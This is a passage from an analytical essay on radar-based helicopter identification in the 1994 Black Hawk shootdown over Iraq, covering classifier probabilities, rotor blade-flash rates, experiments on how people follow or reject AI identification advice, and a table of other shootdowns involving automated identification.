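A classifier is a program that assigns a signal to one type from a list. For a radar echo, software first isolates the target and removes the effect of its speed. It then either calculates chosen features, such as the number of rotor blades, or passes the whole signal to a neural network. Engineers train the network on examples of known types, adjusting it until its outputs match those types.

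For each type on the list, the network calculates a number that measures how well the signal matches. A standard final step called softmax converts these numbers into shares that add up to 100 per cent:

share of type i = exp(zᵢ) ÷ sum of exp(zⱼ) over all the types on the list

Here zᵢ is the match score for type i. If the scores are 4 for a Hind, 1 for a Black Hawk and 0 for a third helicopter, the Hind's share is 94 per cent. If the signal matches all three less well and each score falls by 3, to 1, −2 and −3, the Hind's share is still 94 per cent, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. A high share for the Hind can therefore mean that the aircraft closely resembles a Hind, or only that it resembles the other types on the list even less.

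The share also reflects the mix of types in the training examples. If half the examples were Hinds and half Black Hawks, a well-calibrated score of 95 per cent means that a Hind is 19 times as likely as a Black Hawk to produce the signal. The contact has a 95 per cent chance of being a Hind only where the two types are equally common. Where only one unknown helicopter in 50 is a hostile Hind, the same signal means a 28 per cent chance that the contact is one.

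### How well present classifiers do

Researchers often summarize a classifier's performance on a fixed list of aircraft types by its average recall and precision. Recall is the proportion of aircraft of a given type that the classifier labels correctly. Precision is the proportion of its labels for that type that are correct.

These averages don't show how often the system confuses one particular friend with one particular enemy, which is what a pilot most needs to know. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of 12 types, and precision and recall for the enemy type are both 90 per cent. If the false "enemy" labels come evenly from the other 11 types, the label multiplies the odds that the aircraft is that enemy rather than any particular one of the others by 99. If they all come from a single lookalike, the label multiplies the odds against that lookalike by only 9.

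Viewing angle matters too, since a range profile changes as the aircraft turns. *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness* (2026) tested several kinds of classifier on three datasets and found that they did better when also given an estimate of the angle. That helps only if the training data cover that angle. *Teaching large language models to see in radar* (2025), which studies recognition from a handful of examples, uses simulated data covering 12 types across 60 degrees horizontally and up to 15 degrees above or below. Its measured data contain three aeroplanes. Success on these data is weak evidence that a classifier could identify a helicopter seen from behind and above.

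Recognizing that an aircraft is not on the list is a harder problem, called open-set recognition. The classifier needs a way to output "none of these", for instance by rejecting any signal too far from all its training examples. A stricter limit rejects more unknown aircraft, but also more familiar ones in unusual conditions. The problem is hardest when the unknown aircraft closely resembles a known type. *Near out-of-distribution detection for low-resolution radar micro-Doppler signatures* (2022) studied this case with simulated rotorcraft whose classes differed only in having one, two, four or six blades. *P-SER* (2026) addresses the related task of adding new types to an already trained range-profile classifier.

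A classifier's designers might think they had covered the Black Hawk because the type was on their list, even if none of their examples had wing tanks. Accuracy averaged over many types would not show how often the classifier would call a Black Hawk with tanks a Hind. Someone would have to test it on Black Hawks in that configuration.

### What the rotor gives away

The rotor can help distinguish a Black Hawk from a Hind when external fuel tanks cannot. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lists external tanks for the Hind, so tanks alone could not have shown which helicopter was which. FAS also lists five main rotor blades for the Hind, while Mobility Engineering's *Evaluation of Aeronautical Design Standard* describes the Black Hawk's main rotor as having four. Because the tanks do not turn, they do not change the rhythm of the rotor.

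Each blade reflects radar most strongly at the instant it lies square to the beam, which produces a brief "blade flash". On a rotor with an even number of blades, every blade has another directly opposite. One is moving towards the radar and the other away, and they flash together. On a rotor with an odd number, the approaching and receding blades take turns. Berndt, Nel and colleagues (2021), in *Probability of Helicopter Blade Flash Interception in Search Radar*, express this in two formulas, where N is the number of blades and f is the number of rotor turns per second:

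flashes per second = N × f if N is even, or 2 × N × f if N is odd

The table applies them to published rotor dimensions and normal rotor speeds.

| | Black Hawk | Hind |
|---|---|---|
| Main rotor blades | 4 | 5 |
| Rotor speed (turns per minute) | 258 | 240 |
| Rotor radius (metres) | 8.18 | 8.65 |
| Speed of blade tips (metres per second) | 221 | 217 |
| Blades passing a fixed point per second | 17.2 | 20.0 |
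| Blade flashes per second | 17.2 | 40.0 |
| Time between flashes (milliseconds) | 58 | 25 |

The tip speeds are nearly the same because aerodynamics limits most helicopters to a narrow range, but the flash rates differ by more than a factor of two. Engineers knew of this method in 1994. Five months after the shootdown, La Grange and Hol received a US patent, *Apparatus for the observation and indentification of helicopters* (1994), for a radar that combined the flash rate with the symmetry of the rotor to indicate the type of helicopter.

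The symmetry matters because the simpler blade-passing rate can mislead. In *Characterization of Helicopter Rotor Blade Modulation in UHF and Microwave Bands*, Keusgen, Schultze and colleagues (2026) sent radio signals up through the turning rotors of three military helicopters to a receiver on an airport tower. The rotors split the signal into frequencies evenly spaced by the blade-passing rate, which is the number of blades times the rotor speed. The spacing was 21.8 hertz for the four-bladed Tiger and 18.5 hertz for the six-bladed CH-53. By that measure alone, a Tiger is closer to a five-bladed Hind than to a four-bladed Black Hawk, and a CH-53 lies between the Hind and the Black Hawk.

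Real flashes also deviate from the formulas. Berndt and colleagues warn that blades bend in flight, so the approaching and receding flashes of an even-bladed rotor may not coincide. If a radar counted them separately, a Black Hawk would appear to flash 34 times a second, not far from a Hind's 40. Cilliers also found that the receding flashes of a small helicopter, the Robinson R44, were sometimes invisible. A Hind whose receding flashes disappeared would show 20 a second, close to a Black Hawk's 17.2. Distinguishing those two rates by their basic frequency takes about 1 ÷ (20 − 17.2), or 0.36 seconds of steady observation.

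### Range, angle and dwell time

Cilliers tested a fuller method in August 2007 on nine civilian helicopters flying near Pretoria. A ground radar tracked each helicopter, and software formed an image from the changing frequencies of the blade-tip echoes, then used it to estimate the number of blades, their length and the rotor speed. For a three-bladed AS 350B about 6.5 kilometres away, the estimated blade length was wrong by 12 centimetres and the rotor speed by less than 1 per cent. A Black Hawk and a Hind differ by 47 centimetres in blade length and 7 per cent in rotor speed, so they could still be told apart with errors of that size.

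The method worked at up to 14 kilometres for the AS 350B but performed badly on the Bell 407 even at close range. None of the helicopters had five blades, and Cilliers notes that counting the traces of individual blade tips becomes very difficult above four blades when the signal is weak. Identifying the exact model requires much more precision. In a database of over 100 helicopters, blade length alone gave a 70 per cent chance of naming the right model only if the error was below one centimetre. Some related models had identical rotors, so measuring the rotor could not tell them apart.

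Wickson first detected the helicopters at about 40 miles, far beyond the range of these trials, but he fired from about four miles, well within it. The comparison is only rough, because a fighter's radar has different power and looks down at mountains, whose echoes compete with the helicopter's. Even weak blade echoes can sometimes be detected. In *Radar Detection of Helicopters at low SNR using Time-Frequency Transforms*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2018) detected the main blades of two hovering helicopters 60 per cent of the time when the blade signal was about 250 times weaker than the noise. They used 150 milliseconds of data and claimed only a coarse classification.

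A fighter has an advantage over an AWACS in dwell time, the time a radar beam stays on its target. Cilliers's method needed a dwell time longer than one full turn of the rotor, which is 233 milliseconds for a Black Hawk, and worked best below 400 milliseconds. A fighter that has locked on can easily keep its beam on the target that long. A search radar that turns 15 times a minute with a beam two degrees wide illuminates each target for only 22 milliseconds per turn. Berndt and colleagues' approximation implies that it would catch a flash from a Black Hawk's rotor on about 38 per cent of its sweeps, and one flash is not enough to measure the flash rate.

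The radar also has to send pulses fast enough to guarantee that it hits every flash. At a frequency of ten gigahertz, the formulas give a Black Hawk's flash a length of about 34 millionths of a second, which requires nearly 30,000 pulses a second. Real flashes often last longer, so a lower rate can be enough. When Cilliers measured one helicopter with 21,000 pulses a second, the frequencies folded over one another and the estimate of blade length was wrong by 1.81 metres, so a machine that used it to name a specific type would have named the wrong one.

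Because the main rotor's blades sweep through every horizontal direction, an approach from behind need not hide their pattern, which is an advantage over a range profile. The difference in height matters more. If Wickson was 500 feet above the helicopter and 1,000 feet to the side, he was looking down at about 27 degrees, and the blade tips would have seemed 11 per cent slower than they were. Software that ignored the angle would have underestimated the blades' length, although the timing of the flashes would have stayed the same. A banked turn tilts the rotor and causes similar errors. If a ridge hides the helicopter, the radar receives no rotor echo, so the software should return no result.

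### What a verdict does to odds of 49 to 1

The value of a verdict depends on how often the machine gives it for each kind of helicopter. All the figures here are illustrative. As in the earlier calculation, the pilot starts with odds of 49 to 1 that the contact is hostile. Using Bayes' rule, he multiplies those odds by the verdict's likelihood ratio.

Suppose a good classifier can output only "Hind" or "Black Hawk", and it outputs "Hind" for 95 per cent of Hinds and 5 per cent of Black Hawks. A "Hind" output multiplies the odds that the helicopter is a Hind by 95 ÷ 5, or 19. A second classifier also labels 95 per cent of Hinds correctly, but its training data contained no Black Hawks with tanks, and it labels 60 per cent of those as Hinds. For a helicopter with loaded wings, a "Hind" output from the second classifier multiplies the odds by only 95 ÷ 60, or about 1.6.

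| Classifier | Verdict | Likelihood ratio | Odds of hostile | Probability of hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | "Hind" | 19 | 931 to 1 | 99.9% |
| Good | "Black Hawk" | 1/19 | 2.6 to 1 | 72% |
| Trained without tanks | "Hind" | 1.6 | 78 to 1 | 98.7% |
| Trained without tanks | "Black Hawk" | 1/8 | 6.1 to 1 | 86% |

At the pilot's starting odds, a Hind remains more likely even after the good classifier correctly reports a Black Hawk. Of 1,000 contacts at those odds, 980 would be Hinds and 20 would be Black Hawks. The classifier would label 19 of the Black Hawks correctly but also mislabel 49 of the Hinds as Black Hawks, so 49 of its 68 "Black Hawk" verdicts would be wrong. The arithmetic is correct, but the problem is the pilot's belief that 980 of the 1,000 contacts would be Hinds. A pilot who started with odds of 49 to 1 that the helicopter was friendly would raise them to 931 to 1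 after the same verdict.

A pilot who is 72 per cent sure that a helicopter is an enemy could fire if the rules required only that an enemy be more likely than not, but not if they required 95 per cent certainty, or odds of 19 to 1. If he has already counted the missing IFF replies and the helicopter's outline, his odds before the verdict are 294 to 1, and a verdict of "Black Hawk" lowers them to about 15 to 1, or 94 per cent, just short of the 95 per cent requirement. So one good contrary cue can stop an attack by a pilot who expects an enemy, but only if the rules set a strict standard of proof.

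The weaker classifier's "Hind" verdict adds almost no evidence, but it is dangerous because the pilot may still give it the full factor of 19 measured in trials on clean Black Hawks. He would then think his odds had risen from 49:1 to 931:1, when they had risen only to 78:1.

Testing on a realistic mixture of helicopters would not fully solve this. Suppose a third of Black Hawks carry tanks, and the weaker classifier mislabels 60 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. Its error rate over all Black Hawks is then about 23 per cent, which gives its "Hind" verdict a likelihood ratio of 4.1. A pilot who had already counted the loaded wings as evidence, with a ratio of 3, might multiply the two and get 12. But this would count the effect of the tanks twice, because they make a Black Hawk's wings look loaded and also make the classifier more likely to mislabel it. If the helicopter is a Black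 Hawk, the pilot has already seen that it has tanks, so the relevant error rate is 60 per cent. The verdict's ratio is then 1.6, and the product is less than 5.

The good classifier's factor of 19 would pass this check if the classifier relied on the rotor, since a Black Hawk's tanks do not affect how many blades it has. An answer of "unknown" can also be useful evidence. If a machine returned "unknown" for 5 per cent of Hinds and 50 per cent of Black Hawks with tanks, that answer would cut the odds that the helicopter was an enemy tenfold, from 49 to 1 to about 5 to 1.

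### How a machine comes to share the pilot's error

The most obvious way for a machine to repeat the pilots' mistake is to share a gap in their training. A classifier would have had that gap if engineers had built it from the pilots' training pictures, which left out the external fuel tanks, or from simulated radar echoes of a Black Hawk without them. Using a different sensor does not help if its training examples omit the same configuration or viewing angle. Cilliers suggests that an air force should first teach a recognition system its own aircraft, which would at least focus the work on errors that lead to friendly fire. The engineers would still need to know every configuration in which the aircraft fly, and in 1994 they would have had to ask the Army for that information.

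A machine can also share a pilot's error if both rely on the same mission data. Cilliers proposes weighting a helicopter classifier by how often each type occurs in an area, which generally makes it more accurate. Over northern Iraq, weights based on past flights would have favoured Black Hawks, but weights based on the F-15 pilots' flow sheet would have treated them as almost absent.

Suppose a machine took prior odds of 49 to 1 in favour of a Hind from the flow sheet, and its sensor then favoured a Black Hawk by 19 to 1. It would combine the two and display "Hind, 72 per cent". The pilot would see support for his own view, although the only new evidence pointed the other way. If he then multiplied his own 49 to 1 by the displayed odds, he would count the flow sheet twice and reach 126 to 1 instead of the correct 2.6 to 1. With no sensor evidence at all, the machine would display "Hind,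 98 per cent", and the same mistake would take him to 2,401 to 1.

The pilot's own judgement can also return to him as apparent confirmation. A fusion system combines reports from several sensors and aircraft into a single track that everyone on the network sees. When Wickson reported two Hinds by voice in 1994, the controller replied "Copy, Hinds". On a modern network, a controller might enter that report as the track's identity, which would change the symbol on the fighter's display to hostile. A pilot who did not know where the label came from could take it for confirmation from the AWACS. If his sighting had a likelihood ratio of 3, counting the returned label as new evidence would raise the combined ratio to 9, and counting a second return would raise it to 27, even though nobody had looked at the helicopters again.

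Software can avoid double-counting if it records the source of each report and counts each report only once. This is harder when someone has already merged several reports into one label and discarded the details, and harder still when a person's earlier identification was used to train the model. NextGen Defense reports that, after the F-35 test, engineers labelled new emitters and retrained the model within minutes. Fast retraining can prepare the model to recognize new signals before the next flight, but it can also spread mistakes. If an engineer labels a friendly signal as hostile because a pilot said it was, the model learns to repeat the pilot's error on other aircraft.

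Engineers can measure how many errors pilots and the machine share by testing both on the same contacts. Suppose each mistakes 20 out of 100 Black Hawks for Hinds. If the errors are unrelated, both should be wrong about the same helicopter about four times. If both are wrong about the same helicopter 15 times, the machine agrees with 75 per cent of the pilots' misidentifications. If the machine also agrees with 95 per cent of their correct Hind identifications, its agreement multiplies the odds that a helicopter is a Hind by about 1.3. With unrelated errors it would multiply them by 4.75, even though the machine's overall accuracy would be the same.

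## Experiments on how people use identification advice

A classifier that makes different mistakes from a pilot can correct his, but only if he is willing to change his mind. If he is, he will also be misled when the classifier is wrong. Automation bias means following a machine's advice, or relying on the absence of a warning from it, when the available evidence shows that the machine is wrong. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. Experiments have measured both, but few of them involved people who might have to fire on an aircraft.

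### The aircraft task in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn used the task closest to the Black Hawk case. They tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, based on three features: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds, each with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features could be hidden completely.

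After participants gave a first answer, a supposed team member usually recommended an identification. The instructions described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested. The software chose at random whether the recommendation was right. Participants then saw their first answer again and could keep or change it. In about one round in nine, they received no advice and their first answer was final.

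Participants changed their answer after 23 per cent of recommendations. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent among people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent among those with a moderate background, and 16 per cent among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI are overconfident in it, while those who know more have learned its limits.

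Changing an answer is not in itself a mistake, however, since half the advice was right. The average participant also got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. Participants with perfect practice scores changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got every practice round wrong, so people took some account of their own ability.

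### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Matching the groups by age improved on some earlier work. *Leading the Convoy*, which studied people whose human and automated aids conflicted, compared 29 special operations members (average age 38) with 126 students (average age 19).

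Kahn and colleagues analysed the easier rounds with AI advice because the picture in those rounds showed enough for participants to check the recommendation. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. By the paper's count, cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of the trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

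When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3 per cent of trials and civilians in 18.2 per cent. These estimates come from a statistical model of those trials alone, adjusted for age, sex, practice score, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 for civilians, do not overlap.

The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the instructions described it as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when they described it as still being tested. For civilians the rates were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group. The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as these, so comparisons between the rates are more useful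 than the rates themselves.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in decision-making and AI explains the cadets' results, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 volunteered. They took part in 2025, whereas the civilians took part in 2022, when far fewer people had used AI chatbots. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but people were not randomly assigned to attend West Point, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the academy's teaching from differences in who goes there.

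### What the percentages count

The two sets of figures for wrong advice differ mainly because they have different denominators. The 702 civilians did 3,510 easy rounds in total and received AI advice in about 45 per cent of them, or roughly 1,580, which is close to the 1,592 in the published analysis. The same calculation for the cadets gives 519, and the analysis covers 516. So the 9.0 and 3.9 per cent figures appear to be shares of all easy rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, while the model's rates are shares of only the rounds with wrong advice, which are about half as many.

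This also changes the meaning of the 45 per cent figure for algorithm aversion. The paper says it analysed only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but its totals are too large for that. They seem to include rounds in which correct advice agreed with a correct first answer and the participant kept that answer. A count based on whether people switched would record those rounds as rejections of correct advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which studies how people use biased advice, explains that such rounds should be left out because nobody can tell whether a person relied on advice that matched their first answer.

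A rough correction is possible because the software made right and wrong advice equally likely, so each kind should have appeared in about half the rounds.

| Easy rounds with AI advice | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,592 | 516 |
| Participant switched to wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Participant kept the first answer after correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
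| Remaining rounds | 731 | 267 |
| Estimated rounds with wrong advice | 796 | 258 |
| Switches to wrong advice, as a share of those rounds | 18% | 8% |
| Estimated rounds in which correct advice fixed a wrong first answer | 78 | 29 |

The estimated shares of 18 and 8 per cent are close to the model's results, which supports this reading of the totals. The last row is much less certain, because an uneven random split could move the civilians' figure by about 40 in either direction and the cadets' by about 23. On the central estimate, correct advice fixed a wrong answer in about one in ten rounds in which people received it.

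That still understates what advice can do, because advice can only fix a wrong answer. If first answers were as accurate as the practice rounds, correct advice fixed about 20 per cent of the civilians' mistakes and 49 per cent of the cadets', while wrong advice overturned about 35 per cent of the civilians' right answers and 10 per cent of the cadets'. That would make the cadets good at telling good advice from bad, but they made so few mistakes that the 49 per cent could easily be 10 or 90. The evidence is firmer that wrong advice misled the cadets less often. The paper's counts do not establish its further claim that both groups were far more prone to reject good advice than to accept bad advice.

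### Soldiers and pilots with older aids

Research on automated advice began with much simpler machines. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied people who flew simulators with an automated monitor. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students watch a set of gauges that always gave correct readings. When the monitor failed to announce an event, students using it noticed 59 per cent of the events, compared with 97 per cent for students who had only the gauges. When the monitor recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65 per cent of the time.

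Experience gave limited protection. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in 1998 and included a false engine-fire warning that no other instrument supported. The pilots shut the engine down, and about two-thirds later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared. They had filled in evidence to fit the warning, much as the students in the playing-card experiment filled in colours to fit what they expected. A false "Hind" label might similarly affect a pilot's memory of a three-second look.

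Other researchers studied aids that let soldiers query a target much as IFF does. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2001) had 91 college students use an aid to search 226 slides for a soldier. The aid was right about 90, 75 or 60 per cent of the time. The students made errors on 27 per cent of the slides where the aid was wrong and 13 per cent of those where it was right. They therefore over-relied on the aid more often than they under-relied on it, although some of the slides on which it failed may have been harder for people too.

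Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied how people respond to a missing reply, the kind of result that misled Wickson. Their 24 participants used a simulated rifle aid whose "friend" signal was always right. Its "unknown" signal, which appeared when no reply came back, correctly indicated an enemy either 67 or 80 per cent of the time. Participants who knew these rates adjusted their willingness to fire more appropriately than those who had to work them out from experience. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson later found that showing the aid's reliability as part of the identification symbol helped. No one could have given Wickson a comparable rate, because nobody had measured how often friendly helicopters over northern Iraq failed to return an IFF reply.

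In at least one experiment, reported in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003), twelve military police soldiers fired real rifles fitted with an identification aid while wearing goggles that let through different amounts of light. The aid was either always right or right 60 per cent of the time. Both the goggles and the aid's reliability significantly affected the results. Because only twelve soldiers took part, the experiment is better evidence that these effects occur on a firing range than of their size.

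Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 active-duty aviators carry out several simulated flying tasks at once, with automation that was 70 or 90 per cent reliable. The aviators' reported trust in automation did not predict how much they used it, but they were more likely to accept a prompt to switch it on when their mental workload was higher. A pilot making a visual pass has a high workload, so he may accept an identification that he would question on the ground, even if he describes himself as sceptical. However, the aviators in this study handed over tasks such as tracking and managing resources, and none had to identify a target.

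Expertise in the subject seems to help a little. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) gave teaching decisions to tutors and to members of the public. When an AI label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66 per cent of the time and the public 76 per cent, a difference in the same direction as the West Point result. Both groups did better on those questions without AI advice.

More accurate aids may make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently very accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. People who rarely see an aid make a mistake have little reason to keep checking it. An identification system that is right 99 times in 100 would still prevent far more mistakes than it caused, but its users would be less likely to catch the mistakes it did make.

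### Advice before and after a first judgement

A radar classifier might label a contact while it is still miles away, before the pilot has seen it, or only after he has flown past it and called it a Hind. In *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Steyvers and Kumar call advice concurrent if it appears with the problem and sequential if it comes after the person's own first decision. They treat advice that people have to ask for and advice that arrives after a delay as two further types.

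Early advice can lead people to an answer they would not have reached on their own. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), participants tried to identify a terrorist from the results of a scan. Nobody in the group without advice chose suspect C. Before committing to an answer, participants in another group learned that an AI had picked C. In that group, 35 per cent chose C, and many said they did so because AI does not make mistakes.

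Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, compared people who made a judgement before seeing an AI's assessment with people who made it afterwards. They asked 150 people to use witness statements to rate the probability that each of three defendants was guilty as high, medium or low. The AI, which was fictitious, was right about the first two defendants and wrong about the last. On the last case, 66.2 per cent of those who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with only 36.8 per cent of those who saw it first.

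The benefit of judging first shrank once people saw the AI's wrong assessment. When they could accept or change that assessment, the share with a right answer fell from 66.2 to 43.2 per cent. Among people who had seen the advice at the start, 34.2 per cent were right, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Seeing the advice early helped in the two cases in which the AI was right. Of the people who had already seen its assessments, 63.2 per cent judged both cases correctly, compared with 35.1 per cent of those who had not.

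Of the 74 people who had judged first, only ten ended with the AI's wrong verdict, while 32 were right and 32 chose "medium". The AI's contradiction had mostly made people unsure. Uncertainty counts as an error in a courtroom exercise with clear testimony, but a pilot who became unsure after a machine contradicted his identification of a Hind would have a good reason not to fire.

A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, used only testimony that clearly indicated guilt or innocence. When the testimony indicated innocence and the AI was wrong, people who had not yet seen the AI's assessment put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100, compared with 28 for people who had seen it. So early advice had some effect even when the evidence was clear. Wickson's view of the helicopters was much less clear, which would have left more room for a label to influence what he saw.

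Letting people decide when to receive advice does not solve the problem either. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked people whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from a program that was right 92.5 per cent of the time. When 80 participants could choose whether to see the program's answer, they asked for it in 27 per cent of trials, apparently when they were unsure. They followed it more often than when it appeared automatically, but their overall accuracy did not change. A pilot who is sure that he has seen a Hind would be unlikely to ask for advice.

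### Advice that agrees and advice that contradicts

The effects of agreement are clearest in two experiments on simulated drone strikes, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each. Each image was marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants identified the missing symbol from memory and rated their confidence. They then heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. Participants didn't know that the robot agreed or disagreed at random. The first experiment had 135 participants and the second, run online, had 423.

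| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Answers kept after the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Average change in confidence after agreement (100-point scale) | +16 | +16 |
| Average change in confidence for people who kept their answer after disagreement | −9 | −8 |

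The robot's opinions were random, so its agreement was no evidence that an answer was right. People still became 16 points more confident when it agreed. They could not have known that the opinions were random, and agreement from a competent adviser should raise confidence. But they had no evidence that the robot was competent, and it had told them it could be wrong. A pilot would be in a similar position if his aircraft labeled a contact "Hind" just after he had called it one, and nobody had told him how often the machine and pilots make the same mistake.

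The participants who kept their answer after a disagreement had an average initial confidence of about 66 out of 100, compared with about 50 for those who reversed it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports the same pattern among 27 people, across 206 trials in which AI advice contradicted their first answer. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of adopting the advice by 0.58. If a person at the middle of the scale would adopt it half the time, a person at the top would adopt it about a quarter of the time.

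Wickson was probably nearer the top of such a scale. Expectation would therefore have made a contradictory cue less effective when he most needed it, and the reversal rates of 58 and 67 per cent are poor guides to what he would have done. More encouragingly, Holbrook and colleagues found that people reversed an identification of "enemy" more readily than one of "civilian". If pilots share that reluctance to kill, a machine that outputs "Black Hawk" may influence a pilot who is about to fire more than a machine that outputs "Hind" influences one who is holding back.

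In another experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 86 people matched faces and saw the program's answer only when it contradicted their own, so any initial agreement came before they saw a label. They changed their minds after 44 per cent of these contradictions. When the program was wrong and they were right, they kept their answer 84 per cent of the time. Their overall accuracy was 93.2 per cent, slightly above the program's 92.5 per cent. It did not differ significantly from their accuracy when the program's answer was always shown.

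This arrangement depends on people and the program making different mistakes. In 26 per cent of the cases in which the program was wrong, the participant had already made the same mistake, so no warning appeared. These shared errors made up 1.9 per cent of all decisions, while wrong advice that people accepted made up 0.9 per cent. Together, the two kinds of error came to 2.8 per cent, compared with 2.1 per cent when the program's answer was always visible. A classifier trained without images of Black Hawks with wing tanks would often have made the same mistake as Wickson, who called out "Hind", and so given no warning.

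Few experiments record whether agreement stops people from looking for more evidence, which is the most important question for the Black Hawk case. A further experiment by Kokje and colleagues comes closest to measuring this. In it, 77 people always saw the program's answer and could press a key to see how similar it had rated the two faces. They asked for the rating in 20 per cent of trials when the answer was wrong and 12 per cent when it was right, and those who asked were less likely to accept the answer. This suggests that people check when an answer looks wrong to them, and that they would have no such reason to check an answer that matches what they think they have seen.

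People also seek advice to confirm what they already believe. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a 2024 review, cites research in which people consulted human advisers after forming their own opinion, and notes that few researchers have tested how timing affects the use of AI advice. Wickson was seeking this kind of confirmation when he asked May to "confirm Hinds", and a "Hind" label on his display would probably have satisfied him at least as well as May's reply did.

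### How far the cockpit differs from these experiments

Participants in the aircraft, drone and face experiments had no strong grounds to expect a particular answer. In the drone task, half the symbols marked enemies and half marked civilians, and participants began with an average confidence of about 55 out of 100. The F-15 pilots, by contrast, were confident that the zone held no friendly helicopters. Other experiments, such as the one in which a dispatcher misled police officers, tested the effect of expectation but did not include advice from a machine. Given both sets of results, it is reasonable to predict that a confident pilot would accept a label that matched expectations and resist one that contradicted them, but no experiment described here tested expectation and machine advice together.

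Most of the experiments also tested one person at a screen. A participant in the aircraft task could not ask a wingman what he saw, call an AWACS or mishear a reply. *Errors in the Heat of Battle* (Wilson, Salas and colleagues, 2007) cites a US Army analysis of friendly fire on the ground before the 1991 Gulf War, which attributed 45 per cent of incidents to poor coordination and 29 per cent to misidentified targets. In a real flight, a label could also give a controller who doubted the pilots a reason to speak up.

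The West Point cadets identified still pictures without holding a weapon, and few of the other participants were pilots. It is hard to know which way this biases the results. People might be more careful in real danger than in a survey, though participants in the drone experiments were already reluctant to fire on an imaginary target. Danger also adds workload, and the army aviators were more likely to accept automation when their workload was higher.

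The most important difference may be that participants usually had to choose between two answers. If contrary advice made them doubt an identification, they could not fly past again or ask for help, so the experiments recorded only whether they changed their answer or rejected the advice. Wickson could have spared the helicopters without accepting that they were Black Hawks. He only had to become unsure enough to wait, and he had time. Switching rates therefore probably understate how often a contrary cue would prevent an attack, provided that the pilot's orders told him to hold fire when in doubt.

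A closer test would put fighter pilots in a simulator with a flow sheet that omits a friendly helicopter. It would vary when the cue appears and whether it agrees with the pilots' first identification, and record how often they fire, make a second pass, or call the Airborne Command Element.

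## Other shootdowns in which automated identification had a part

Without such a test, the best evidence of how armed crews treat a machine's output comes from shootdowns in which automated equipment helped identify the target. Inquiries into these cases can show how machine and human errors combine, but not how often, because mistaken attacks that a machine prevents are rarely investigated.

An automated identification system can reinforce an error by giving output that supports it. It can also fail to stop an error, either because its correct output has no effect or because it gives no useful output.

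| Aircraft lost | What the equipment indicated | What people did with it | Effect of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | A climbing aircraft sending a code that airliners use; on a separate display, a stray military code | Reported a descending F-14 fighter | One output reinforced the error; the others failed to interrupt it |
| British Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile | Accepted the classification and fired | Started the error |
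| US Navy F/A-18C, 2003 | Apparently an Iraqi missile, at two batteries | Took the matching reports as confirmation | Reinforced the error |
| US Navy F/A-18F, 2024 | An unknown contact | Took it for a cruise missile | Failed to interrupt the error |
| Three US F-15Es, 2026 | Not established | Not established | Cannot yet be classed |
| US F-16, 2026 | Not established | Not established | Cannot yet be classed |

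### What Aegis displayed before the loss of Iran Air 655

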